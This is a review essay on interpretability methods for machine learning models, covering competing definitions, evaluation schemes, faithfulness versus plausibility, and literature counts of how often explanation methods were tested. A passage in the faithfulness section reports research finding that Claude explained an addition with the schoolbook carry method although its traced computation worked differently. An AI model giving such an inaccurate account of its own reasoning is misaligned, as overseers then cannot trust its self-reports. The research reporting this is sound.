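# Progress in interpretability methods for complex machine learning models since the early explainable AI reviews

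## What interpretability means and how it can be judged

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine learning model works or why it gave a particular output. Many authors use "explainability" for the same thing, though some separate the two. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that develops and tests ways of making these models understandable to people. A developer chooses a model's general form, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Lenders use such models to score applicants, and courts in the United States use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again.

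The reviews published between about 2017 and 2020 stressed the importance of interpretability and complained that researchers seldom tested their methods for producing it. Whether the field has improved since then depends partly on how one defines improvement, because researchers have never agreed on what a good explanation is.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that many systems, such as ad servers and postal-code sorting, need no explanation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. They traced the demand for explanation to "incompleteness", meaning that people want something from the model that nobody managed to write into its training objective. An engineer cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a bank may want fair lending without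 being able to put fairness into a formula. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had made a similar argument about a hiring algorithm, which should respect ethics and the law as well as pick productive staff, although developers can rarely optimise for ethics or legality directly.

### Why reading the parameters does not help

People can understand some models by reading their parameters. A linear model multiplies each input feature, such as age or blood pressure, by a weight and adds up the results, so a positive weight on age means that the output rises with age. A deep neural network instead passes its input through many layers, each of which combines the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A parameter deep in the network sets how strongly one unnamed intermediate number affects another, and its effect on the final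 output depends on the rest of the network and the input.

The scale of large models makes it hard to explain them both completely and understandably. According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), the image classifier ResNet has about 50 million parameters and carries out about ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture. A print-out of every parameter and operation would be a complete explanation, but no person could follow it, since checking one operation per second would take more than 300 years. Gilpin and colleagues therefore judged explanations on two scales: interpretability, meaning that a person can understand the description, and completeness, meaning that the description is accurate enough to let the person anticipate the model's behaviour in many situations.

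The same difficulty is greater with language models. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude models learned their own strategies during training, and that these strategies are spread over billions of computations for every word and are inscrutable to the developers. Anthropic's researchers could trace circuits, which are sets of connected internal parts that together produce a behaviour, but their method captured only a fraction of the computation. Even for a prompt of only tens of words, they needed a few hours to understand the circuits it revealed.

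Researchers call a model that is too large or tangled to read in this way a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies the term to a model that a company keeps secret, even if the model is simple. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2026 critique, adds that opacity depends on who is looking, since a developer may be able to trace a model's calculations while a domain expert still has no idea of the science behind them.

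### Where explanations come from and what they cover

One way to avoid the problem is to build an inherently interpretable model, whose designers restrict its form so that a person can follow its logic. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. The model was built from the records of 12,586 patients and is a list of seven if-then rules with competitive accuracy. The alternative is a post hoc explanation, which is produced after a model has been trained and does not change it.

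Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the rejection of one loan application. A global explanation concerns the whole model. An astronomer who wants to know which features generally govern the formation of galaxies needs a global explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) writes a local explanation as e(f(x)) and a global one as e(f), where f is the model, x an input and e the explanation method. For an inherently interpretable model, e = f, since the model serves as its own explanation. Local and global explanations need not match. In a nonlinear model, a feature's effect can depend on the other features, so the feature can matter a great deal for one person and hardly at all for another, which a global average does not show.

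The main families of method are these:

- Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output; for an image, the scores form a heat map, often called a saliency map.
- Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output.
- Surrogate models are simpler models that imitate the complex one, either everywhere or only near one input.
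- Data attribution traces an output back to the training examples that influenced it.
- Concept-based methods search a network's activations, the numbers it computes at its internal layers, for patterns that stand for human concepts; sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few such patterns, belong to this family.
- Mechanistic interpretability identifies a network's internal parts and the computations they carry out.
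- Written explanations put the reasons into words, as in a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer.

### What would count as success

A single example shows how far apart the definitions lie. Murdoch and colleagues report a study in which researchers predicted the risk of death within 60 days for pneumonia patients, using 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had the form

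g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g a fixed transformation of it and β₀ a baseline. Each fⱼ is the effect of one feature alone, which one can draw as a curve, and each fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of a pair, which one can draw as a heat map. Looking through these pictures, the researchers found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals had treated asthmatic patients so aggressively that they died less often than others, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have moved them down the queue.

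Most people would call that model interpretable. They would have different reasons for saying so.

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a person understands. By this definition, a method succeeds if it helps people understand the system. For example, doctors who see a model's curves should catch more of its errors than doctors who see only its predictions, and an experiment can test whether they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that their definition leaves open what an explanation is. They were objecting to the then-common habit of declaring a type of model interpretable because it looked interpretable.

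Lipton argued that "interpretability" covers several separate ideas, and that a claim of interpretability means nothing until its author picks one. Three of these ideas are forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can step through its whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if one can prove things about its training, such as that it always arrives at a single solution. Another idea is post hoc explanation, which can convey useful information without showing the mechanism. By these standards the pneumonia model is decomposable but hardly simulatable, because it has 46 curves as well as the heat maps. Lipton also doubted the common belief that linear models and decision trees are inherently clearer than neural networks, since a very deep tree may be harder to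 understand than a compact network. Even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on a survey of more than 250 publications, mainly from the social sciences, on how people explain things to each other. The paper defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and it reports four findings about explanations. They are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened instead of another. They are selective, because people expect one or two causes and not the full list. They are social, because the explainer fits them to what the listener already believes. Finally, people find causes more satisfying than probabilities.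 Miller gives the example of an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. When a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, a good answer is that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. The answer can leave out the number of eyes and wings, even though the program also used them. On this view, a stack of 46 curves does not explain to a doctor why one patient ranks below another, whereas "because she has asthma" would.

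Rudin argues that interpretability can have no all-purpose definition because what makes a model interpretable varies by field. Designers usually constrain an interpretable model's form so that it is useful to someone or respects known facts, for example by forcing the predicted risk to rise with a certain variable. For tabular data, small size is often a good measure of interpretability, since people can handle only about five to nine things at once. The pneumonia model counts as interpretable because its curves are the model itself. A post hoc explanation would not make a black box interpretable, however helpful it seemed, because Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot be faithful to the model on every input.

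Murdoch and colleagues require predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the data), descriptive accuracy (how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned) and relevancy (whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem). A doctor diagnosing one patient and an engineer checking a classifier for racial bias need different information from the same model. Unlike the other accounts, theirs defines the aim as using a model to extract knowledge about the subject matter, such as disease or genes. That aim carries a risk, since the asthma curve had high descriptive accuracy and was highly relevant, but a reader who took it for a fact about asthma would have been badly wrong.

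Some of these positions conflict. Someone who follows Miller will cut an explanation down to a cause or two, which makes it less complete. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to present a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limits, and they want systems to offer more detailed versions as well. Murdoch and colleagues expect readable models to lose some predictive accuracy on complex data, whereas Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, especially for tabular data with meaningful features. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a claim that a method is inherently interpretable should face the same tests as a post hoc method. Researchers had treated attention, a component that weights the parts of an input, as inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on it.

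Recent papers still define interpretability and explainability differently. Gilpin and colleagues had reserved "explainable" for models that are interpretable and also complete enough to answer questions and withstand an audit. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses interpretability for understanding a model's inner workings and explainability for connecting that understanding to existing scientific knowledge. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying XAI methods, defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues write that the field still has no consensus on what constitutes an explanation, and that only 11% of the conference papers they examined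 define their goal formally. Two papers can therefore both report a more interpretable model but measure entirely different things.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim responded to the confusion over definitions by proposing a scheme that classifies evaluations of interpretability by who takes part and how realistic the task is. Later authors widely adopted it.

In an application-grounded evaluation, experts carry out the real task. For a method meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers have doctors use it to diagnose patients and measure whether they spot more errors or discover new facts. An important baseline is how well explanations written by people help others with the same task. This type of evaluation gives the strongest evidence of usefulness, but it is also the most expensive because experts' time is scarce.

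A human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people and the real task with a simpler one that keeps its essence. Participants may see two explanations and choose the better one. In forward simulation, they receive an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must name a change to the input that would change it. These experiments suit general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best when they are short of time.

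A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy, such as the number of rules in a list or the share of weights that are zero, and shows that one method scores better than another. A better score does not by itself show that people find the model easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy or the type of model. They also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

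Doshi-Velez and Kim intended the levels to inform each other. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. One cell might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Statistical analysis of the table could show which tasks have similar needs and which proxies predict success. They conceded that filling the table would be expensive, as every cell requires an evaluation in a real application. Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues find that researchers still treat the levels separately and optimise automatic scores without checking whether these correlate with any benefit to users. They propose treating each automatic score as a hypothesis and testing it against people's performance on one specific task, which is close to the original plan.

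Human judges in experiments tend to prefer simple descriptions, so a researcher who relies on their ratings may build a system that persuades people without informing them. Gilpin and colleagues repeat this warning from earlier work.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the Co-12 properties

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that many authors did not separate the two. They thought this confusion was dangerous because a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a defendant's risk score may be worse off than one who reads none.

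A model's explanation of its own reasoning can be plausible without being accurate. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the sum 36 + 59 and traced its internal computation. They found parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit exactly, which then combined to give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, in which one adds the digits and carries the 1. That is a sound way to add and a plausible account, but it looks nothing like the computation the researchers traced, although Anthropic says the tracing, itself an explanation method, may introduce artifacts. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from texts written by people but had to develop its own way of doing them.

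Human judgement cannot detect this kind of failure. Jacovi and Goldberg reasoned that people who understood the model well enough to say whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. They also invented a case to show that better user performance does not prove faithfulness. In it, a system highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, so they accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. They do better with the system than without it, even in an application-grounded experiment, although the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning.

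Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests they surveyed:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain them alike.
- A model that decides similarly on similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so deleting the parts with the highest scores should change the output.

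All of these assumptions are open to doubt. Two pupils can get the same marks on every test by different methods, and the words of a sentence do not contribute independently. These doubts help explain why the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Different proxies for faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and their results vary across tasks and models.

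Perfect faithfulness is probably the wrong target. An explanation simpler than the model drops information, so a critic can always find an input on which the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, and asking when a method is faithful enough to use. That standard seems more workable, but researchers must then say how much faithfulness is enough for each purpose.

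Faithfulness and plausibility are only two of the qualities one might want in an explanation. Nauta and colleagues combined the qualities proposed in conceptual papers into twelve, called the "Co-12" properties, and sorted these into three groups.

| Group | Property | A good explanation in this respect |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | is faithful to the model |
| | Completeness | covers enough of the model's behaviour |
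| | Consistency | is the same whenever the input is the same |
| | Continuity | changes little when the input and output change little |
| | Contrastivity | sets this output apart from others that might have occurred |
| | Covariate complexity | uses features, and combinations of them, that mean something to a person |
| Presentation | Compactness | is short enough to take in |
| | Composition | has a clear format and wording |
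| | Confidence | includes an accurate measure of certainty |
| User | Context | fits the user's needs and level of expertise |
| | Coherence | agrees with what the user knows and believes; in other words, is plausible |
| | Controllability | lets the user correct it or interact with it |

Output-completeness is the extent to which an explanation accounts for the model's outputs, and reasoning-completeness is the extent to which it describes the model's internal process. A surrogate model that reproduces every prediction may be fully output-complete without reflecting any of the original model's reasoning. Some properties conflict, such as completeness and compactness. The value of another property, confidence, is disputed because people are poor at judging probabilities. Nauta and colleagues therefore reject a yes-or-no verdict on interpretability and recommend several tests that cover as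 many of the properties as possible.

An explanation can score well on most of the list and still be useless to the person who receives it. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention counterfactual explanations that would require a person to change their age or race. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that its model would have approved the same application from someone ten years younger. This may be exactly true of the model, and it is short, contrastive and easy to understand. But it fails on context because the applicant cannot act on it. The same explanation would be very useful to an auditor looking for age discrimination.

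## What the reviews of 2017 to 2020 counted

The complaint that researchers seldom tested their explanations rests largely on a few literature reviews from 2017 to 2020. Only some of these reviews include counts, while the others describe papers that their authors thought important. The reviews with counts differ on which papers belong to the field and what qualifies as a test, so their percentages cannot be read as a trend over time.

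### How many papers tested their explanations

Nunes and Jannach published the most detailed of these counts in 2017, in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*. They studied "advice-giving systems", which include expert systems (which mostly apply hand-written rules) and recommender systems (which suggest films or products). In August 2016 they searched ACM, IEEE, ScienceDirect and Springer Link for papers that combined "explanation", "justification" or "argumentation" with a term for such a system. They found 1,209 papers, kept 386 after reading the abstracts, and kept 217 of those after reading the full texts.

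A paper qualified if it proposed a technique for generating explanations, described a tool that provided them, evaluated them or studied their foundations. The explanations had to concern a particular decision and be meant for the person making it. This requirement excluded papers on graphics that help data scientists inspect a model. It also excluded papers that extracted rules from a neural network without describing how a user would see them.

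Of the 217 papers, 101 proposed a technique and 89 described a tool. Nunes and Jannach found an evaluation beyond a toy example in 40 of these 190 papers, or 21.1%, although their text gives 21.5%. Their standard was low, since even a measurement of computing speed counted. User studies made up 52.4% of the evaluations, so only about a tenth of the 190 papers included one.

The 21% figure averages over more than three decades, and the rate varied a great deal within them:

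| Period | Techniques evaluated | Tools evaluated | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 0 of 15 | 0 of 17 | 0% |
| 1990s | 5 of 23 | 3 of 39 | 12.9% |
| 2000s | 11 of 22 | 1 of 18 | 30.0% |
| 2010 to August 2016 | 19 of 41 | 1 of 15 | 35.7% |

The combined rate rose after 2010 because techniques, which researchers evaluated far more often than tools, made up more of the later papers. The rate for techniques alone fell slightly, from 50.0% to 46.3%. Nunes and Jannach noted that papers devoted entirely to evaluation had become more common and took this as a sign of a maturing field. There is little evidence in their table that people who proposed new techniques had become more likely to test them.

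The overall figure is low largely because it includes old expert systems. Nunes and Jannach suggest that evaluation standards were probably lower in the 1980s and 1990s. They add that in some papers the explanations were a side feature of, for example, a recommendation algorithm, and the authors evaluated only the algorithm. 46% is a better estimate than 21% of how often the inventors of an explanation technique tested it in the years just before the XAI boom.

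Many of the tests were also weak. Nunes and Jannach recorded the number of participants in 45 user studies, including those from papers devoted to evaluation. The median was 54, and the numbers ranged from 7 to 556. The most common measure by far was a questionnaire about participants' impressions, which researchers used in 29 studies. Only five studies measured whether participants made correct choices or completed tasks.

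Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, suspected that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves instead of for users, and looked for signs of this in 23 articles. The articles came from the "Related Work" list on the website of a 2017 explainable AI workshop. The organisers had asked the community to suggest relevant reading for the list, so Miller and colleagues did not choose the articles themselves. They set aside one survey of cognitive science and judged 17 of the other 22 articles to be about explainable AI.

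Each article scored 1 if it cited social science research on explanation that was based on experiments with people, and 2 if its authors had also derived their algorithm from such research. According to the text, four of the 17 articles cited relevant research and one of those four built a model on it, but the table gives four articles a score of 1 and a fifth a score of 2. Miller and colleagues also found that four of the 14 on-topic articles with something to evaluate had used data from experiments with people in their evaluations.

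Miller and colleagues called their survey "merely illustrative", and it covered too few articles to be much more. Citing social science is also a poor sign of whether researchers care about users. The article that introduced LIME, a local surrogate method, scored 0 for such citations, but it describes a series of experiments with people, and Miller and colleagues praised the work.

### The 5% figure

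*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018) gives a much lower number. Later papers often cite this survey for the claim that only 5% of XAI papers deal with evaluation, but they disagree about what the 5% measures.

Adadi and Berrada gathered 381 papers from 2004 to 2018. They searched several databases and preprints for words such as "interpretable", "transparency" and "black box", combined with terms for AI or particular learning algorithms. They then followed the references and citations of the papers they selected. Their survey has four themes: strategies for explaining models, the measurement of explanations, the human side of explanation, and the choice between explaining and predicting. They concentrated on papers that were highly cited or covered a theme well.

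*A Taxonomy for Human Subject Evaluation of Black-Box Explanations in XAI* (Chromik and Schuessler, 2020) describes the 5% as papers that "evaluate XAI methods and quantify their relevance". *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes them as papers that explicitly focused on a deeper evaluation. The figure is also cited as the share of papers that conducted any empirical evaluation.

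These claims are very different. Five per cent of 381 papers is about 19. If those 19 were mainly about evaluation, many of the other 362 could still have tested the methods they proposed. If only 19 contained a test of any kind, nearly the whole field was publishing untested methods.

The 5% is probably the share of papers that focused on evaluation. Measurement was one of the survey's four themes, so sorting the papers by theme would have produced such a share. Adadi and Berrada would have had to look for experiments in all 381 papers to find out how many contained any test. A rate of 5% for any test would also be far below the 46% that Nunes and Jannach found for recent techniques and the four in 14 that Miller and colleagues found for experiments with people. The samples differ, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how many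 methods went untested. It fits better with Adadi and Berrada's weaker point that few methods existed for assessing explanations.

### Whether anyone counted methods for complex models

None of these reviews seems to give the share of XAI papers that propose a concrete method for explaining a complex model, which would be the most useful figure to have.

For *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vilone and Longo (2020) searched Google Scholar for "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable machine learning" and "interpretable machine learning". The searches returned several thousand results, but Vilone and Longo decided that only the first ten pages could contain relevant articles. They found almost 200 peer-reviewed publications in those pages. They then searched the reference lists of these publications, and the reference lists of what they found there, until nothing new turned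 up. They ended up with about 350 articles.

They divided the articles into reviews, discussions of the concept of explainability, new methods and evaluations of methods, and they reported that research effort leaned towards new methods. The share of new methods still does not answer the question, because the category includes methods for systems built from experts' knowledge as well as for models trained on data, and one article can fall into several categories. The evaluation category also does not show how many methods had been tested. It covers studies whose purpose was to assess methods, so an article that introduced a method and tested it briefly might not appear there.

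In Nunes and Jannach's table, 101 of the 217 papers (47%) proposed a technique, but most of the systems in their sample were not complex models. Knowledge-based approaches made up 68.3% of the decision methods they recorded, and machine learning 24.5%. Their inclusion rule also affected the 47%, because proposing a technique was one way a paper could qualify. Dividing 101 by the original 1,209 search results would give an even worse measure, because a search for "justification" and "decision making" also returns papers unrelated to explaining a computer's output.

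Other surveys from the period give no usable share. *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti and colleagues, 2018) classified methods by the problem they address, the type of black box and the kind of explanation wanted. This helps researchers find a suitable method, but a collection of methods cannot show how common each one is in the wider literature. Gilpin and colleagues thought it infeasible to review every paper and concentrated on deep neural networks. They distinguished methods that explain how a network processes an input from methods that explain what information it holds internally, and they put networks designed to produce explanations in a separate category.

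*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta et al., 2020) plots the number of publications per year that mention the field in their title, abstract or keywords. The number rises steeply from about 2017. It measures interest in the field, and an opinion piece adds as much to it as a paper with a new method.

The reviews support the rough conclusion that proposals for methods made up a large part of the literature. Miller and colleagues noted that almost all the articles on their list described ways to generate explanations automatically. Adadi and Berrada classified most of the papers they reviewed as presenting methods that work with any machine learning model. Nauta and colleagues later analysed 312 papers that introduced methods. These findings don't establish what percentage of papers before 2020 proposed a method, so any quoted figure should come with a source for the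 count.

### Too few methods, no definition, too little testing

Writers who cite these reviews tend to run together three complaints that have very different support.

The claim that there were too few methods has the least support in these reviews. Vilone and Longo described a "plethora" of methods, regretted that the trend was far from over and wanted someone to organise the scattered results. A more defensible complaint is that few methods suited modern models. Nunes and Jannach found only 11 approaches that did not depend on how the underlying system reached its decisions. They thought such approaches deserved more work, since machine learning algorithms were becoming more complex and were sometimes confidential, but warned that the explanations may not be faithful. Gilpin and colleagues also judged existing approaches insufficient, especially for deep networks.

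The reviews repeatedly complained about definitions. Guidotti and colleagues observed that each method had its own definition of interpretability, often implicit. Adadi and Berrada found none of the common terms, such as "understandable" or "intelligible", specific enough to formalise. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues objected to authors who used "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. These judgements came from wide reading and no one quantified them, but Nunes and Jannach met a practical consequence when they tried to classify what researchers had asked in their questionnaires and found no standard vocabulary. Their own labels left so much room for interpretation that they published a tag cloud instead of frequencies. In 21 of the 190 technique and tool papers, they found no sentence that indicated what the explanations were for.

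Only the complaint about testing is backed by counts, and those counts measure different things. Nunes and Jannach looked for any kind of evaluation, whereas Miller and colleagues looked for data about human behaviour. A computational test of faithfulness would therefore count as an evaluation for Nunes and Jannach but would not meet Miller and colleagues' criterion. Miller and colleagues did not think that every paper needed an experiment with people, and they accepted proxy measures, especially for models in early development.

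A low rate of testing is also compatible with a sizeable number of tests. Chromik and Schuessler searched the Scopus database in September 2019 for evaluations of explanations with human participants and found 653 candidate publications. After screening, 133 of them reported such an evaluation for a black-box model. The search was not designed to show what fraction of the field these publications represent.

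### What such reviews can and cannot show

Each of these counts depends on its search terms. Nunes and Jannach did not search for "interpretable" or "machine learning", so they could easily have missed a paper about an interpretable classifier. Chromik and Schuessler noticed that early research does not use the term "XAI" or its long form. A curve of publications that mention "explainable artificial intelligence" therefore partly tracks the spread of the term and makes the field look younger than it is. Vilone and Longo stopped after ten pages of results, so Google Scholar's ranking determined their starting set. Following references from that set could only add work that papers in the collection had cited.

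The choice of venues also affected what the reviews counted. Nunes and Jannach left out preprints because they assumed that their four databases held most peer-reviewed computer science. Vilone and Longo also required peer review, while Adadi and Berrada accepted preprints. Nunes and Jannach missed at least one important paper, by Bilgic and Mooney, because it appeared at a workshop outside the four databases. That paper introduced a way of testing explanations in which people rate an item before and after they see the explanation, and this became the second most common measure in the user studies.

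People also have to decide what each paper contains. For most papers in Nunes and Jannach's review, one researcher made that decision, and a second gave an opinion only on borderline cases. Chromik and Schuessler both screened the publications in their review and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus, which is safer but takes more work. Miller and colleagues had only 17 on-topic articles, so reclassifying one moves a result by about six percentage points.

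Rules about what to include can change a result just as much. Nunes and Jannach excluded 57 technique and tool papers that said they provided explanations but gave no details. If these were included and none contained an evaluation, the 21% would fall to about 16%. Nunes and Jannach also checked only the paper that introduced each technique or tool, so those evaluated only in later papers counted as unevaluated. This can make the field look worse than it was.

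A review can reliably show change over time within its own sample, such as the rise in evaluated techniques between the 1980s and the 2000s, if it applies the same rules throughout. Comparing percentages from different reviews is much riskier. For example, *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) gives a rate of 19% for papers that applied explanation methods, which is close to Nunes and Jannach's 21% but comes from a different kind of paper. The denominator can matter even more than the sample. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) uses the same set of evaluations to report human evaluations in 54% of the papers that its keyword search marked as making claims about people and in 0.7% of all XAI papers.

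## How the literature has changed since 2020

Since 2020, several groups have counted XAI papers on a larger scale than the early reviews did. Researchers now publish far more about interpretability, and most of their papers still propose a new method. Computational tests have probably become more common, but there is no good evidence that formal definitions or experiments with people have.

### More papers in more fields

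*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. A keyword search found 3,101 of them. Each had to match at least two terms from a list that included "explainability", "saliency" and "feature importance", because papers with only one match were hard to filter. Jacovi then added papers from curated reading lists, picked others by hand from the 2,000 works the collection cited most, and followed citations until no new papers turned up.

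Computer science dominates the collection, but the topic has spread to other fields. Growth outside computer science was strongest in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and the number of medical papers grew exponentially. A rising share of papers had authors from more than one field. Computer scientists cited XAI papers from psychology more often than psychologists cited XAI papers from computer science, so some computer scientists were at least looking at research on people. The pattern was reversed for medical papers, which mostly cited computer scientists. Jacovi warns that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and papers that use the expected vocabulary.

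Publication counts for later years depend heavily on the search. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), Scopus lists 8,097 publications from 2025 with both "machine learning" and "interpretable" in the title, abstract or keywords. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science for the exact phrase "interpretable machine learning" and found 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024. Most of the eightfold gap probably comes from the exact phrase, because the looser search also picks up any paper whose abstract calls its model interpretable.

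Machine learning grew quickly over the same period, so a rising total could reflect a larger field. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) allow for this growth in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*. They labelled the topics of 80,814 papers from five large conferences between 2017 and 2025. The conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022 (19,800 compared with 8,733). The number of papers labelled "interpretability" grew to 4.4 times its 2022 level, so the topic's share of accepted papers roughly doubled.

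Reviews have multiplied too. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a systematic review of other systematic reviews. Its search of five databases, plus one article added by hand, produced 197 distinct articles, of which 40 passed screening. Most of the rest used the right keywords but did not review explanation methods. Research from the 40 reviews fills large grids that pair types of explanation with types of data and model, and only 14 combinations had no research. A filled cell does not mean that the combination worked. The review begins with its own glossary because the field had not agreed on its terms.

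### What the papers of 2014 to 2020 tested

Nauta and colleagues, who also devised the Co-12 properties, produced the best count of how researchers tested new methods before 2021. In May 2021 they searched for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret" in the titles of papers from twelve major conferences, which covered general AI, machine learning, computer vision, language, data mining and web search. The search returned 606 papers from 2014 to 2020, of which 494 remained after they removed workshop papers, tutorials and other companion papers. Of those 494, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine learning model, including 312 that introduced a new one.

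The earlier reviews left open what share of XAI papers propose a method. These numbers give a rough range of 63% to 86% for these conferences. The 312 papers are 86% of the 361, which is probably too high because that group excluded surveys and conceptual papers. They are 63% of the 494, which is probably too low because a title search for "explain" also returns papers that have nothing to do with explaining models.

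Nauta and colleagues then checked how each of the 312 papers supported its method. 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples of explanations that look sensible. Another 58% included a quantitative test, and 22% included a user study, with some papers doing both. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, so about 16 papers, or 5% of the 312, had the kind of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim considered the strongest.

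The yearly figures start in 2016 because the sample contains only eight papers from 2014 and 2015. From 2016 to 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell, the share with quantitative tests rose slightly, and the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one became more common in 2019 and 2020.

Nauta and colleagues concluded that evaluation was maturing, partly because their 58% was much higher than the 5% and 21% in earlier reviews. That comparison is weak because the 5% probably measures something else and the 21% comes from a sample of mostly knowledge-based systems. The modest trend within their own sample is better evidence. Their standard was at least stricter than Nunes and Jannach's, because they did not count measuring computing speed as testing an explanation.

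Of the roughly 180 papers with quantitative tests, 73 measured only one Co-12 property, often coherence, which is agreement with what people already believe. For example, a researcher might measure how well a heat map overlaps the part of a photograph that a person would identify as the dog. An explanation could score highly on this test even if the model had used the grass in the background. Correctness, which is agreement with the model itself, was tested less often than coherence or output-completeness.

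Researchers who apply an existing explanation method evaluate it less often than those who propose their own. In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber examined 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied AI to a practical problem and described the result as explainable or interpretable. They counted any experiment on the quality of the explanations as an evaluation, and found one in 35 papers. Of the 49 papers that proposed their own way of explaining the model, 16 evaluated it, compared with only 10 of the 102 that used the software library for SHAP, a popular feature attribution method. This suggests that many researchers treat a popular tool as already proven, although the search covered only papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME, so the rates may not hold for other methods.

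### What papers since 2023 claim

To count more recent work, Moshkovitz and colleagues collected papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR whose abstracts contained words such as "explainable" or "interpretability". They used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers mainly about explaining models, which left 617. They then used it to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The questions covered only what a paper claims, so a paper that reports a poor test of faithfulness counts the same as one that reports a good test.

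Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the model's answers by answering 25 randomly chosen questions about individual papers, and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere between 70% and 96%. Errors matter most for uncommon features. If the model found a feature in 11% of papers, but wrongly answered yes for 5% of the papers that lacked it, about two-fifths of its yes answers would be mistakes.

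The model classified 77% of the papers as presenting a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% contained a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability. Of the papers, 56% included experiments on faithfulness, 11% included user studies, and 17% proposed a new evaluation metric. About 76% claimed to show a concrete benefit, such as finding a model's errors or improving its performance.

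Concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, were the most common topic, at 31%. Mechanistic interpretability followed with 19%, then feature attribution with 18%. Data attribution accounted for 2% or 3%. A paper could belong to several topics, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many papers on sparse autoencoders also count as mechanistic interpretability. Feature-importance scores had been the most common type of explanation in Nauta and colleagues' sample.

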